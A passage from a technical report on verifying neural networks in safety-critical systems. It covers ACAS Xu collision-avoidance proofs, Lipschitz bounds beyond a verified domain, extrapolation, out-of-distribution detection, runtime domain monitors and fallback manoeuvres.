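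This proof covers the system's whole input range, but the range is small, and the proof requires the intruder to fly straight and the ownship to turn at exactly the assumed rate. It fails if either aircraft's turn rate can vary slightly. With new networks that raise the alarm earlier, the proof succeeded for variations of 0.2 degrees per second, but these networks alerted more often. The method also could not prove safety when both aircraft flew at the same speed, or when position measurements could be wrong by 5%. Because the method overestimates what can happen, these failed proofs do not show that a collision can occur.

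Bak and Tran applied their method to the larger ACAS Xu networks at the same two speeds, 200 and 185 feet per second. They proved the rounded system safe in 60.6 seconds on a server with 128 virtual processors, or roughly two hours of processor time. The original networks cause collisions at other speeds, so a closed-loop proof at one pair of speeds is weak evidence about any other pair.

### A complete answer for vertical advisories

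Other researchers have studied networks for vertical advisories, including those of VerticalCAS. These networks are separate from the 45 ACAS Xu networks, but the studies show how to resolve a closed-loop claim completely over a declared range.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer used differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proving properties of systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. Earlier researchers had used it to prove which vertical manoeuvres are safe in which situations. Teuber and colleagues used that proof to derive a requirement for each individual network decision, which is that the network must choose a safe manoeuvre whenever the aircraft can still avoid a collision. If it always does, the safety proof applies to the network for encounters of any length.

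This makes open-loop properties much more useful than they were in the original ten properties. Each query still checks one decision, but the requirement comes from the physics of the encounter and the queries cover every relevant state.

The declared range included intruders in level flight, altitude differences of up to 8,000 feet, vertical speeds of up to 100 feet per second for the own aircraft, and 6 to 40 seconds until the aircraft meet horizontally. It excluded "clear of conflict" advisories. There is one network for each previous advisory. Of the eight tested, the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were found safe after about 20 minutes of computation each, and the other six were unsafe.

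For those six, the method listed every region of inputs that violates the property, from 5,259 regions for one network to 49,428 for another. In one published case, a network that has told the pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more then advises a descent, which leads to a near mid-air collision six seconds later. A partial search also found counterexamples for the two safe networks when the intruder could climb or descend, which the proof did not cover.

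Julian and Kochenderfer had earlier proved a vertical system safe, also assuming that intruders fly level. The results don't conflict, because their networks were smaller and their ranges narrower. When they allowed for pilots reacting up to three seconds late, their proof failed too, because the network could reverse its advice repeatedly while the pilot was still following an older instruction. They restored the proof by adding a rule against a second reversal, without changing the networks.

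### The standard system

The collisions found by Bak and Tran do not show that the standard ACAS Xu is unsafe. According to Clavière and colleagues, that system takes its advice from lookup tables. The networks approximate an early version of those tables, so a bad advisory could come from the approximation or from the early table itself. A fault in the early table might no longer exist in the standard one. Replaying the four encounters with the corresponding early table would help to separate the two causes.

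The later open-source systems also differ from ACAS Xu. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes HorizontalCAS and its vertical counterpart as proofs of concept inspired by early prototypes. Neither a proof about these systems nor a collision in the 45 networks establishes whether ACAS Xu itself is safe.

Combining the networks with the table is one way to keep the networks' small size without accepting their errors. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid that uses a network where formal analysis shows that its advice agrees with the table, and falls back on retained parts of the table elsewhere. If the hybrid matches the table everywhere, it is as safe as the table, and the networks don't need a separate closed-loop proof.

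This saves enough memory only if the networks rarely disagree with the table. The thinned table contains 600 million numbers, or about 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. Within Julian and colleagues' limit of 120 megabytes, an aircraft could store the networks and about 5% of the table. The HorizontalCAS networks disagree with their own table in 2.1% of states, which would fit, but the vertical networks disagree with theirs in 5.1%, which is slightly too many. A real design would probably need to store more than the mismatched entries, because a proof of agreement must also cover the space between grid points.

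## Does a verified property hold just outside its domain?

A verified property may hold just outside its domain, but the proof does not rule out a violation there. The ACAS Xu networks, for example, caused a collision at an own speed of 964.1 feet per second, less than 4% below the range in which Bak and Tran had proved the rounded system safe. To show that a property holds beyond its original domain, a developer needs either a limit on how fast the output can change outside that domain or a new proof over a larger one.

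### Two networks with the same proof

Consider two networks with one input and one ReLU neuron each:

$$f(x)=1-100\,\max(0,x-1), \qquad g(x)=1-0.1\,\max(0,x-1).$$

The property requires an output of at least 0.5 for every input from 0 to 1. Both networks output exactly 1 over that range, so a verifier proves the property for both. The margin, which is the distance from the output to the required minimum, is 0.5 for each network.

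The networks behave differently on inputs above 1. The output of $f$ drops below 0.5 as soon as the input exceeds 1.005, while the output of $g$ stays at 0.5 or more up to an input of 6. Nobody could predict this from the proofs, which are identical, or from tests inside the domain, where the networks always agree. A developer can find the difference by running both networks at 1.01, where $f$ outputs 0 and $g$ outputs 0.999. But an image can leave its domain in far too many directions to test them all.

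### Dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant

The missing information is a Lipschitz constant $L$, an upper bound on how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose the output exceeds its required minimum by at least $m$ everywhere in the domain. Moving the input a distance $d$ outside the domain lowers the output by at most $Ld$, so the output still exceeds the minimum by at least

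$$m-Ld.$$

The property therefore holds up to a distance of at least $m/L$. This is $0.5/100=0.005$ for $f$ and $0.5/0.1=5$ for $g$. Both figures are exact because each output falls at its maximum rate all the way from the edge. Most networks reach their maximum slope only in some places, so the property usually holds further out than $m/L$.

The constant must be valid outside the domain as well as inside it. Both functions have zero slope between 0 and 1, so a developer who measured the slope only there would conclude that the property holds everywhere.

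For a classifier, the margin $m$ is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the corresponding Euclidean distance as $m/(\sqrt2\,L)$. The factor of $\sqrt2$ allows for the highest score falling while the second highest rises. They point out that the result guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong.

### Why the extension is small for real networks

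Most networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but its value is hard to calculate. The simplest method, multiplying together a constant for each layer, usually gives a figure that is far too high.

In the toy alarm, for example, the threshold is 2.5 and the score for normal readings is at most 2, so the margin is 0.5. If each reading changes by at most $r$, the score changes by at most $2r$, so the alarm stays silent for readings up to 0.25 beyond the normal range. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a looser bound of $4r$, because each of the two sums in the first layer can change by $2r$ and the second layer adds them. This halves the guaranteed extension to 0.125. But the two sums can't both rise by $2r$, because $x_1+x_2$ rises fastest when $x_2$ increases and $x_1-x_2$ rises fastest when $x_2$ decreases.

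*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) describes why multiplying the layers' maximum amplifications usually overestimates how much the whole network can amplify a change in its input. The product is exact only if the directions that each layer amplifies most line up with those that the next layer amplifies most, which they usually don't. The error compounds with depth. If the method overestimated by a factor of two at each of 20 layers, the calculated extension of the property beyond its domain would be about a million times too small.

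The true constant can also be large. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier, ResNet-56, with one designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1. For the same photograph, ResNet-56's margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, an average slope of about 146, which is steeper than $f$. The other classifier's prediction was guaranteed not to change within a distance of about 0.24, which implies a margin of only 0.34. It was therefore more robust than ResNet-56 despite its much smaller margin.

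Even 0.24 is a small distance. The photograph has 3,072 colour values, and if they run from 0 to 1, spreading the change evenly would shift each by about one level out of 256.

Designers can give a network a low Lipschitz constant by restricting each layer separately, but according to Johnson and Rim, this limits the network more than robustness requires and so reduces the range of functions it can learn. Standard attention layers, which are central to language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based network with guaranteed distances comparable to those of older image classifiers.

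Underestimating $L$ is more dangerous than overestimating it, because it makes the calculated extension too large. One common algorithm approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping it early gives a value that is too low. Software errors matter too. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a flawed program certified 98.42% of a set of test images as robust, although attacks succeeded on more than the remaining 1.58%.

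### Proving the property over a larger domain

A developer can often learn more by enlarging the domain and running the verifier again. For example, the distance-keeping controller commands an acceleration of $a=0.1\,(28-v)-0.2\,c$, where $v$ is the car's own speed and $c$ is the closing speed. Within its ODD, where the car ahead never reverses ($c\le v$), the rule against accelerating while closing at 10 m/s or more holds with a margin of 0.2.

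Now suppose the car ahead does reverse. If $v$ and $c$ each change by up to $d$, the acceleration can change by up to $0.3d$, so the property holds for reversing speeds up to $0.2/0.3 \approx 0.67$ m/s. If the developer instead loosens the constraint to $c\le v+2$ and runs the verifier, the highest acceleration is exactly 0, at $v=8$ and $c=10$, so the property holds for reversing speeds up to 2 m/s. The Lipschitz calculation gives a smaller figure because it also allows the closing speed to fall, although the requirement applies only when $c$ is at least 10.

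The Lipschitz method is more useful when it is unclear in which direction inputs will leave the domain, or when the network is too large to verify over a wider domain. Once $L$ is known, a single run of the network also gives a guaranteed distance around the current input. Neither method proves anything beyond a certain boundary, and some methods, such as that of Chehade and colleagues, search for the furthest such boundary around a given point.

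The developer should also check that the property is still desirable outside the original domain. The toy alarm provably stays silent for readings up to 1.25, but readings above 1 are abnormal, so the developer might want the alarm to sound for them. In that case, the extended proof shows that the alarm misses every abnormal reading up to 1.25.

### When the verifier cannot prove the larger domain

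An inconclusive verifier run is not evidence that the property fails, whether the run covers the original domain or a larger one. *Advancing Neural Network Verification Through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) gives the example of a sign classifier given a partly altered picture. The verifier calculates that the score for "stop" lies between 1 and 3 and the score for "yield" between 2 and 4. Because these ranges overlap, the verifier can't determine which score is higher and may return "unknown".

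Yet the network might give the same answer every time. If the "yield" score is always exactly one point higher than the "stop" score, the network always outputs "yield", even though the ranges are just as the verifier calculated. The ranges don't show that the two scores rise and fall together.

Enlarging the domain tends to widen such ranges, which makes an inconclusive result more likely. Only a counterexample shows that the property fails, and only for that one input. For instance, a verifier that checks $f$ from 0 to 1.01 can return 1.01 as a counterexample, although the property holds for half of the added range.

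### Networks trained for one size of change

Experiments with adversarial training show how robustness can change beyond the limit developers chose. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each training image within a set limit, and trains the network on the altered images. It does not prove robustness, but its limit plays a similar role to the radius of a local robustness property.

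Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained three small networks to recognise items of clothing in greyscale images. One learned only from unaltered images. The other two also learned from images in which each pixel could change, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.1 for one network and 0.2 for the other. Durgule attacked each network on 10,000 test images, using a 20-step search with three random starting points per image.

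| Training budget | Accuracy with no attack | Attack of up to 0.1 | Attack of up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 86.0% | 73.0% | 8.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.4% | 75.3% | 68.2% |

The network trained at 0.1 lost most of its accuracy when the attack budget doubled to 0.2. This was hard to predict from its results at 0.1, where the two adversarially trained networks had similar average losses (a measure of error) of 0.388 and 0.440. The network trained at 0.2 did better against both attacks and was only 1.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. The study covers one dataset and one small architecture, and stronger attacks might lower all the accuracy figures.

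Training for a larger budget doesn't always help at smaller ones. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) tested two larger architectures on colour photographs. Among the adversarially trained networks, the best one at each budget was the one trained for it. An ordinarily trained network's accuracy fell from 95.09% to zero when each colour value could change by 8 of its 256 levels. But the paper's own training method matched or beat the best of these networks at every budget, so robustness need not be tied to one budget.

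The training objective partly explains why robustness can stop near the budget. One common objective for Lipschitz-bounded networks penalises an image only while its margin is below $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the target distance. Once the margin reaches that value, the penalty is zero, and this part of the training no longer pushes the network to be more robust on that image.

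A training method may also use information that is accurate only near each image. Johnson and Rim trained digit classifiers to respond less strongly along a few sensitive directions, which they calculated from the network's activity on the original image. The resulting networks were as robust as those from 40-step adversarial training to changes of up to 1.2% of the image's overall magnitude, but less robust to larger ones. A possible explanation is that a ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of its input space, and larger changes move the image into other regions, where the sensitive directions are different.

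Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) noted that standard adversarial training did not protect networks against larger changes or unfamiliar attacks. Paterson and colleagues compared haze with pixel changes and found that the classifier that withstood larger pixel changes sometimes withstood less haze.

Networks with guarantees can be much more robust than the guarantees show. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) attacked Lipschitz-bounded networks that label every pixel of a photograph. The gap between the guaranteed accuracy and the accuracy under attack widened as the changes to the photograph grew. Part of the gap arises because the guarantee becomes looser, and part may arise because the attacks miss the worst case. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures,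 so it is less certain for larger changes.

### Beyond the training data

A stable output is useful only if it is correct, and data from inside the domain may not determine the correct output outside it. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, compare the sine function with a polynomial that differs from it by less than 1.1% between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. At $3\pi$, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 796. If measurement noise hides the small difference between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, no test on data from that range can reliably show which function produced the data.

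Aguilar and colleagues trained a network on the sine function between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. Its error was 0.3% in that range and 155.9% between $\pi$ and $3\pi$. A second network with the same architecture took $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ as inputs instead of $x$, and its error was 0.3% in both ranges. By choosing these inputs, the developers built in the assumption that the function repeats, which the training data alone could not establish.

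Data from just outside the range can help separate such candidates. If the true relationship were either $f$ or $g$, a measurement at 1.005 would give 0.5 or 0.9995. This is a good reason to collect some data beyond the declared limits, which EASA allows by letting an ODD extend slightly past the OD.

*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) reports inaccurate predictions even for new inputs near the training distribution, and worse ones further away. In one test, a network trained on handwritten digits recognised seven of the ten printed digits fairly well and the other three poorly.

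### Very distant inputs

Far from the data, ReLU networks can become extremely confident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this under a mild condition. A ReLU network has a finite number of linear regions, so an input that moves outwards in a straight line eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each class's score changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the others almost always grows without limit. With two classes, the network's confidence is

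$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},$$

where $s$ is the gap between the scores. A gap of 7 already gives a confidence of 99.9%, even if the input is meaningless.

Hein and colleagues tested this by multiplying the pixel values of random noise images by increasing factors. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was 1.5 for a digit classifier and 8.1 for a classifier of colour photographs. Pixel values in real images have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. But when the researchers brought the scaled images back into the valid range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them.

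Training the digit classifier to be unsure about noise raised the median factor to $3\times10^{15}$ but did not remove the false confidence, which comes from the architecture. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) therefore changes the architecture by adding a class that provably dominates far from the training data. This removes the false confidence, but it can't make the network classify those inputs correctly.

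A network that predicts a quantity also tends to follow straight lines outside its training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that extremely wide two-layer ReLU networks, trained in a standard way, approach a straight line in every direction from the origin. In their experiments on networks of various depths and widths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions, starting just outside the training range.

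Such a network can be right outside the domain if the true relationship is linear and the training data cover every direction. But braking distance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose a network has learned the formula $c^2/12$ for closing speeds up to 20 m/s and then continues in a straight line with the slope it had at 20 m/s. At 36 m/s, it predicts a braking distance of 87 metres, but the car needs 108. The functions $f$ and $g$ are also straight lines beyond the edge, so we can't tell how soon a network will fail just from knowing that it extrapolates linearly.

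Later work shows that these patterns depend on the architecture. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network with GELU neurons, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and found that its output diverged in both directions, although a single GELU neuron grows steadily in one direction and flattens out in the other.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. They proved that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network, trained to convergence, within a finite limit for every input. Without it, some training sets lead to outputs that grow indefinitely. They also trained finite networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. The networks explained about 50% of the variation in the target quantity with normalisation,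 compared with 31% without it.

For a particular finite network, an engineer can derive a bound more directly. After normalisation, the vector of values in a layer of $n$ neurons has a Euclidean norm of at most $\sqrt n$, whatever the original input. If every path through the network passes through that layer, the later layers receive only bounded inputs, and a verifier can calculate bounds on their output. Those bounds may be wide, and an output within them can still be wrong. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge that the correct output may sometimes have to keep growing.

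### When is graceful degradation provable?

Engineers say that a system degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually as conditions leave the domain. A developer can prove this by specifying how much decline is acceptable at each distance from the domain and showing that the system stays within that limit. A Lipschitz constant $L$ gives one such limit, because the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance the input moves.

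A developer can also prove weaker requirements over larger domains. In the distance-keeping example, when the closing speed is at least 10 m/s, the commanded acceleration is at most 0 if the car ahead reverses at up to 2 m/s, at most 0.3 m/s² if it reverses at up to 5 m/s, and at most 0.8 m/s² if it reverses at up to 10 m/s. Marzari and colleagues similarly group the classes "stop" and "yield" as critical signs, so a verifier can prove that the network always reports a critical sign even when it can't prove which one. An analyst has to decide which mistakes are tolerable, because the proof doesn't establish that.

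Safety can change abruptly even when a network's output changes gradually. A classifier's scores may change slowly, but its answer still switches suddenly at a decision boundary. A gentle acceleration of 0.3 m/s² may still lead to a crash if the car ahead is reversing. Ruling out such a crash requires a closed-loop proof that covers the larger range of conditions.

Without a proof, developers can still treat graceful degradation as an empirical regularity if they have measured it over the departures they expect. Durgule's network trained at 0.2 degraded gracefully for attacks up to that size. Extrapolating beyond the measurements is risky, as the network trained at 0.1 shows. Its accuracy fell by 13 percentage points between no attack and an attack of 0.1, so a straight-line forecast would put it at 60% for an attack of 0.2, but the measured accuracy was 8.4%.

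Evidence that comes only from inside the domain does not establish that a network degrades gracefully outside it. This holds even when the evidence includes a complete proof, a comfortable margin and perfect test results, because $f$ and $g$ have all three.

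## How does a running system detect that it has left the domain, and what can it do?

A running system can compare operating conditions with the limits of its operational design domain, check whether each input lies in the verified set, or use a statistical detector to find inputs unlike the training data. Each of these runtime monitors misses cases that another might catch. After an alarm, the system can warn a person, hand over control, stop the vehicle or switch to a simpler controller. These responses take time, so the alarm often has to come before the system reaches the edge of its domain.

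### Three kinds of runtime monitor

A range check compares measured conditions, such as altitude or rainfall, with the limits in the operational design domain (ODD). It consists of a few fixed rules, so engineers can verify it like ordinary software. But it only works for conditions the system can measure, and Torens and colleagues point out that cobblestones might be hard to distinguish from concrete with a sensor. A range check also can't detect novelty data, which differ in a parameter that the ODD doesn't list.

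A verified-set check tests whether the current input satisfies the precondition of a proof. This is easy when the precondition is a set of inequalities on a few measurements. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how the hybrid version of ACAS Xu uses such a check to choose between the network and the lookup table for each input. The table is often needed in states that require an avoidance manoeuvre. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) reports that the networks match the table in only about 57% to 70% of those states.

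This check is much less useful for images. In the digit experiment, small neighbourhoods of the training images contained none of the test images, so a strict check would reject nearly every input.

Developers of camera systems tend to use statistical detectors, which score how closely an input resembles the training data and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold the developer chose. The network can still give a wrong answer on a familiar-looking image, and it may handle an unfamiliar one correctly. A detector that judges inputs one at a time can also miss a change in how often each kind of input appears. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore calls for detecting shifts in the data as a whole as well as unusual single inputs.

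### Why the monitors disagree

A range check and a verified-set check can disagree in either direction.

| Operating conditions | Network input | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | Outside the verified set | It is a dry, bright day, but a smear on the lens blurs the image |
| Outside the ODD | Inside the verified set | A car does 30 m/s in rain, and its speed readings are ones that also occur on dry roads |

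With the smeared lens, the proof doesn't apply, although tests may still support the network's answer. In the rain, the proof applies, but it only shows that the network meets a requirement engineers wrote for dry roads. The system therefore shouldn't ignore an alarm from one monitor just because the other hasn't raised one.

Statistical detectors can also accept inputs outside the ODD or reject inputs inside it, because they depend on what the training data contain. Dario and colleagues compared a public set of synthetic runway images with the range of landing approaches in their ODD. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images (64%) fell inside it. A detector trained on the whole set would have learned to treat many conditions outside the ODD as familiar, so the researchers removed the images that fell outside it before training.

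### Flight tests of a person detector

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) measured how ODD monitoring affected its person detector, which uses a drone's downward-facing camera (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025, *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*). The drone stood in for an air taxi that would have to abort its landing if anyone was on the site.

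The detector's ODD covered altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 m/s and camera angles up to 10 degrees from vertical. The whole aircraft's OD was wider, allowing altitudes up to 100 metres, speeds up to 15 m/s and camera angles up to 45 degrees. The monitor also checked that the drone stayed inside a permitted area.

The team made 12 flights in October 2022, using mannequins in place of people on all but the first. On some flights they deliberately broke the limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They picked 587 of the 6,993 recorded images at random and labelled them by hand.

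| | All labelled images | Only those inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of detections that were correct) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of mannequins detected) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Recall matters more for safety here, because a missed person could lead the aircraft to land on someone. Filtering cut the share of missed mannequins from 49% to 13%. The size of this improvement depends on how many flights broke the limits and by how much, so it doesn't predict the benefit in ordinary service. Even inside the ODD, 13% of mannequins were missed, so meeting the range limits is far from a guarantee of a correct answer.

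On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera vertical, so checks on the altitude, speed and angle limits would not have raised an alarm. A separate monitor measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its grey levels are) and number of edges. The first three were similar with and without tape. But the edge score never exceeded 0.01 with tape, while the lowest score on the comparison flights was 0.1. A threshold between those values would have separated the two groups completely, though lighter blur might be harder to detect.

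These tests took place in good weather, so they don't show how well a monitor would recognise rain or fog. Torens and Gupta, in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, describe a simulator that can add rain, snow and fog and pass its data to an ODD monitor.

### What image statistics can reveal

EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean studied detectors of unfamiliar inputs for a camera system that looks for other aircraft. Their joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), explains that performance measured during development carries over to service only if the images used in development and those seen in service come from the same distribution.

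A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels contains 786,432 values, which is too many for most statistical tests. The usual solution is to reduce each image to a few numbers, such as brightness and contrast, and test those. If the distribution of these numbers changes in service, the distribution of the images must have changed too. But the images can also change without affecting these numbers, because two very different scenes can be equally bright, so the absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm.

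Cima and colleagues suggest measuring parts of the image separately, because the sun may hide an aircraft in one corner while the image's average brightness looks normal. They also warn that brightening a dark image gives it a normal average without restoring the lost detail. A monitor that measures only the brightened image could miss the problem.

More powerful detectors compress each image with an autoencoder and treat a poor reconstruction as a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The compressed form is harder for people to interpret than brightness or contrast. Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their work on operating conditions because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and ODD.

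Cima and colleagues call for developers to quantify the probability that unfamiliar data go undetected, but they report no measured detection rates. They also warn that errors in successive images may be related. This matters for the person detector because Torens and colleagues suggest that a drone could hover for a few seconds and examine the site repeatedly. If misses were independent, a 13% miss rate would give a 0.2% chance of missing the same person three times. But if the person's clothing blends into the ground, the detector may miss them in all three images.

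### Detector results on runway images

Dario and colleagues measured rates for three monitors on the same runway-finding task. They tested the network on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images, by a strict standard that also counts badly placed outlines.

The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach. The input monitor compared four image properties, the same four DLR used, with their ranges in the training images. The internal monitor compared values from the network's last layer with the values that layer had produced for correct detections. The last column below is calculated from the others.

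| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Input | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors roughly halves the number of missed errors, but mostly because they reject 41% of all images. Rejecting the same share at random would have left errors on 12.0% of all images, compared with 10.5% with the monitors. The network is still wrong on more than one in six of the images they accept. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors discard too many correct results for use in safety-critical systems.

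The ODD monitor improved accuracy far less here than in the DLR tests. One likely reason is that DLR flew well outside its limits, while the runway network may still work on approaches slightly outside the permitted range. The runway data also contained no weather information, so the monitor could check only part of the ODD.

Dario and colleagues then altered the images with fog, blur, noise and excessive brightness. The input monitor detected strong changes well. It rejected every image with medium or strong noise and caught nearly all the network's errors in heavy fog. But it rejected about 95% of the heavy-fog images, although the network got about 71% of them right. It also caught few errors under medium "frosted" blur, where the network was wrong on 38.6% of images and the monitor missed errors on 32.7% of images.

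The internal monitor performed worst when the network was least reliable. Under the strongest noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught errors on only 4.7%. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the same network that the noise disturbs. They therefore recommend filtering out clearly abnormal images first and using the internal monitor on the rest.

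### Why no detector works for everything

Detectors have to learn from familiar data alone, because nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024; work first published in 2022) studies when this is possible. It calls detection learnable if an algorithm's error approaches the lowest achievable error as its training data grow, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a specified class.

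Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable if the class includes every possible combination of familiar and unfamiliar data. One obstacle is that the two can overlap. In the take-off example, an ordinary day and a very hot one can produce the same altitude and Mach number, so a detector that receives only those two values cannot tell the days apart. The researchers also proved that detection can be impossible to learn even without overlap, and conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work in every case.

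Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened one of these results and disproved a conjecture from the earlier paper. They showed that a lack of overlap isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if the developer can collect as much data as each case requires and doesn't need to know the amount in advance. Any finite set of training examples fits infinitely many divisions between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

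Detection is easier if every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance $\tau$ from all the familiar ones. A detector can then accept inputs within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples cover more of the familiar region.

The toy alarm's normal readings fill a square with sides of length 1. Let $\tau=0.1$. A 15-by-15 grid divides the square into 225 cells, each less than 0.1 across its diagonal, so one example in each cell is enough to eliminate false alarms. For a 784-pixel image, the same argument requires so many cells that the number has about 1,900 digits, so a guarantee for two sensor readings is little evidence that one is feasible for a camera.

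Inputs just inside an ODD limit also rarely look different from inputs just outside it. If the ODD ends at a visibility of 200 metres, an image taken at 199 metres looks almost identical to one taken at 201. A range check is better suited to gradual changes that the system can measure, while a statistical detector is better suited to a covered lens or a completely different scene. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice partly because the standard test sets have convenient properties. Good results on those test sets are therefore weak evidence that a detector will notice fog that thickens slowly.

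### Proving the property again during operation

A system can verify a new set around each input as it arrives, instead of checking whether the input lies in a set verified earlier. Wei and Liu (2021) call this online verification in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*. At each time step, the verifier must prove the property before the rest of the system uses the network's output.

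Verifying from scratch each time would be slow, so Wei and Liu reuse earlier calculations. In their example, a small network has one input between −5 and 3, and its output must lie between −2 and 12. The first calculation gives output bounds of 0 to 13, which is inconclusive. Splitting the input range at −1 gives bounds of 2 to 10 for the left part and 0 to 5 for the right, which proves the property.

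Suppose the input range then widens to run from −6 to 3. The right part hasn't changed, so its result still holds. For the left part, the verifier has three options:

- It can keep the same split and recalculate only this part.
- It can use a proof prepared earlier for a slightly larger range. If the verifier has already shown that inputs from −6 to 0 give outputs from 0 to 12, the new range needs no further work.
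- It can use a Lipschitz constant. The constant here is 2 and the range has grown by 1, so the old bounds of 2 and 10 widen to 0 and 12.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a network that predicts human movement from nine velocity values. Together, the first and third methods cut the average computation time from 11.2 to 1.4 seconds. Adding the second cut it to 0.95 seconds, but the verified share of the input set fell from 99.9% to 97.0%. Their headline 100-fold speedup comes from a different case, where the inputs stay fixed and only the network's last layer changes.

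Images took much longer. Reusing the split reduced the time for a gradually darkening picture from 64 to 37 seconds. The other two methods need an earlier successful proof, and this classifier wasn't robust enough for one. A camera at 15 frames per second, the top speed of DLR's person detector, would deliver about 550 more images in those 37 seconds. Verifiers have become faster since 2021, but the check still has to finish before the system needs the answer.

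Online verification removes the need to predict every input in advance, but somebody still has to write a useful postcondition. Limits on speed and acceleration make sense for predicted movement, whatever the input. For a sign classifier, a provably stable answer may still be wrong, and the image may not contain a sign. A failed proof also leaves the system without a usable answer. Wei and Liu would stop the process and repair the network, which a moving vehicle can't do on the spot.

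### Warning, handover and stopping

In their hazard assessment, Cima and colleagues rate a traffic detector's failure as minor if the detector warns the crew, because the pilots can then look for other aircraft themselves. They rate a failure without warning as hazardous if another aircraft poses a threat, and the same failure in a fully autonomous aircraft as catastrophic.

A system can warn before it leaves its domain as well as when it does. Torens and colleagues propose several warning levels to give the pilot time to understand the situation. In their design, a light comes on when the monitor rejects an image, and a counter shows how many images fell outside the ODD in the last 30 seconds. The pilot always sees the camera picture and can abort the flight. In these tests, the monitor was not connected to the autopilot, so the response depended on a person. Other researchers have tried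 predicting an autonomous ship's next state and checking whether it would be unfamiliar.

Handover works only if the person can take over. A remote driver, for instance, needs a reliable network connection. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) notes that gaps in coverage can split the area where remote driving is possible into separate "ODD-Islands". The fallback therefore has its own domain, which may not include the place where the car needs help.

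When a trip can't or shouldn't continue, a successful fallback ends in what SAE J3016 calls a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. At level 3, the car alerts a person to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the automated system must be able to reach this condition without help, for example by stopping in its lane or driving to the hard shoulder. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research in which both the timing and the way of stopping affected safety.

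The manoeuvre may take place outside the ODD. A car braking from 36 m/s at 3 m/s² needs 12 seconds and 216 metres to stop, and it must stay in its lane throughout. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a car that leaves its ODD unnoticed. The car can still drive normally but can no longer perform this manoeuvre. If something else then fails, whether the car stops safely may depend on luck.

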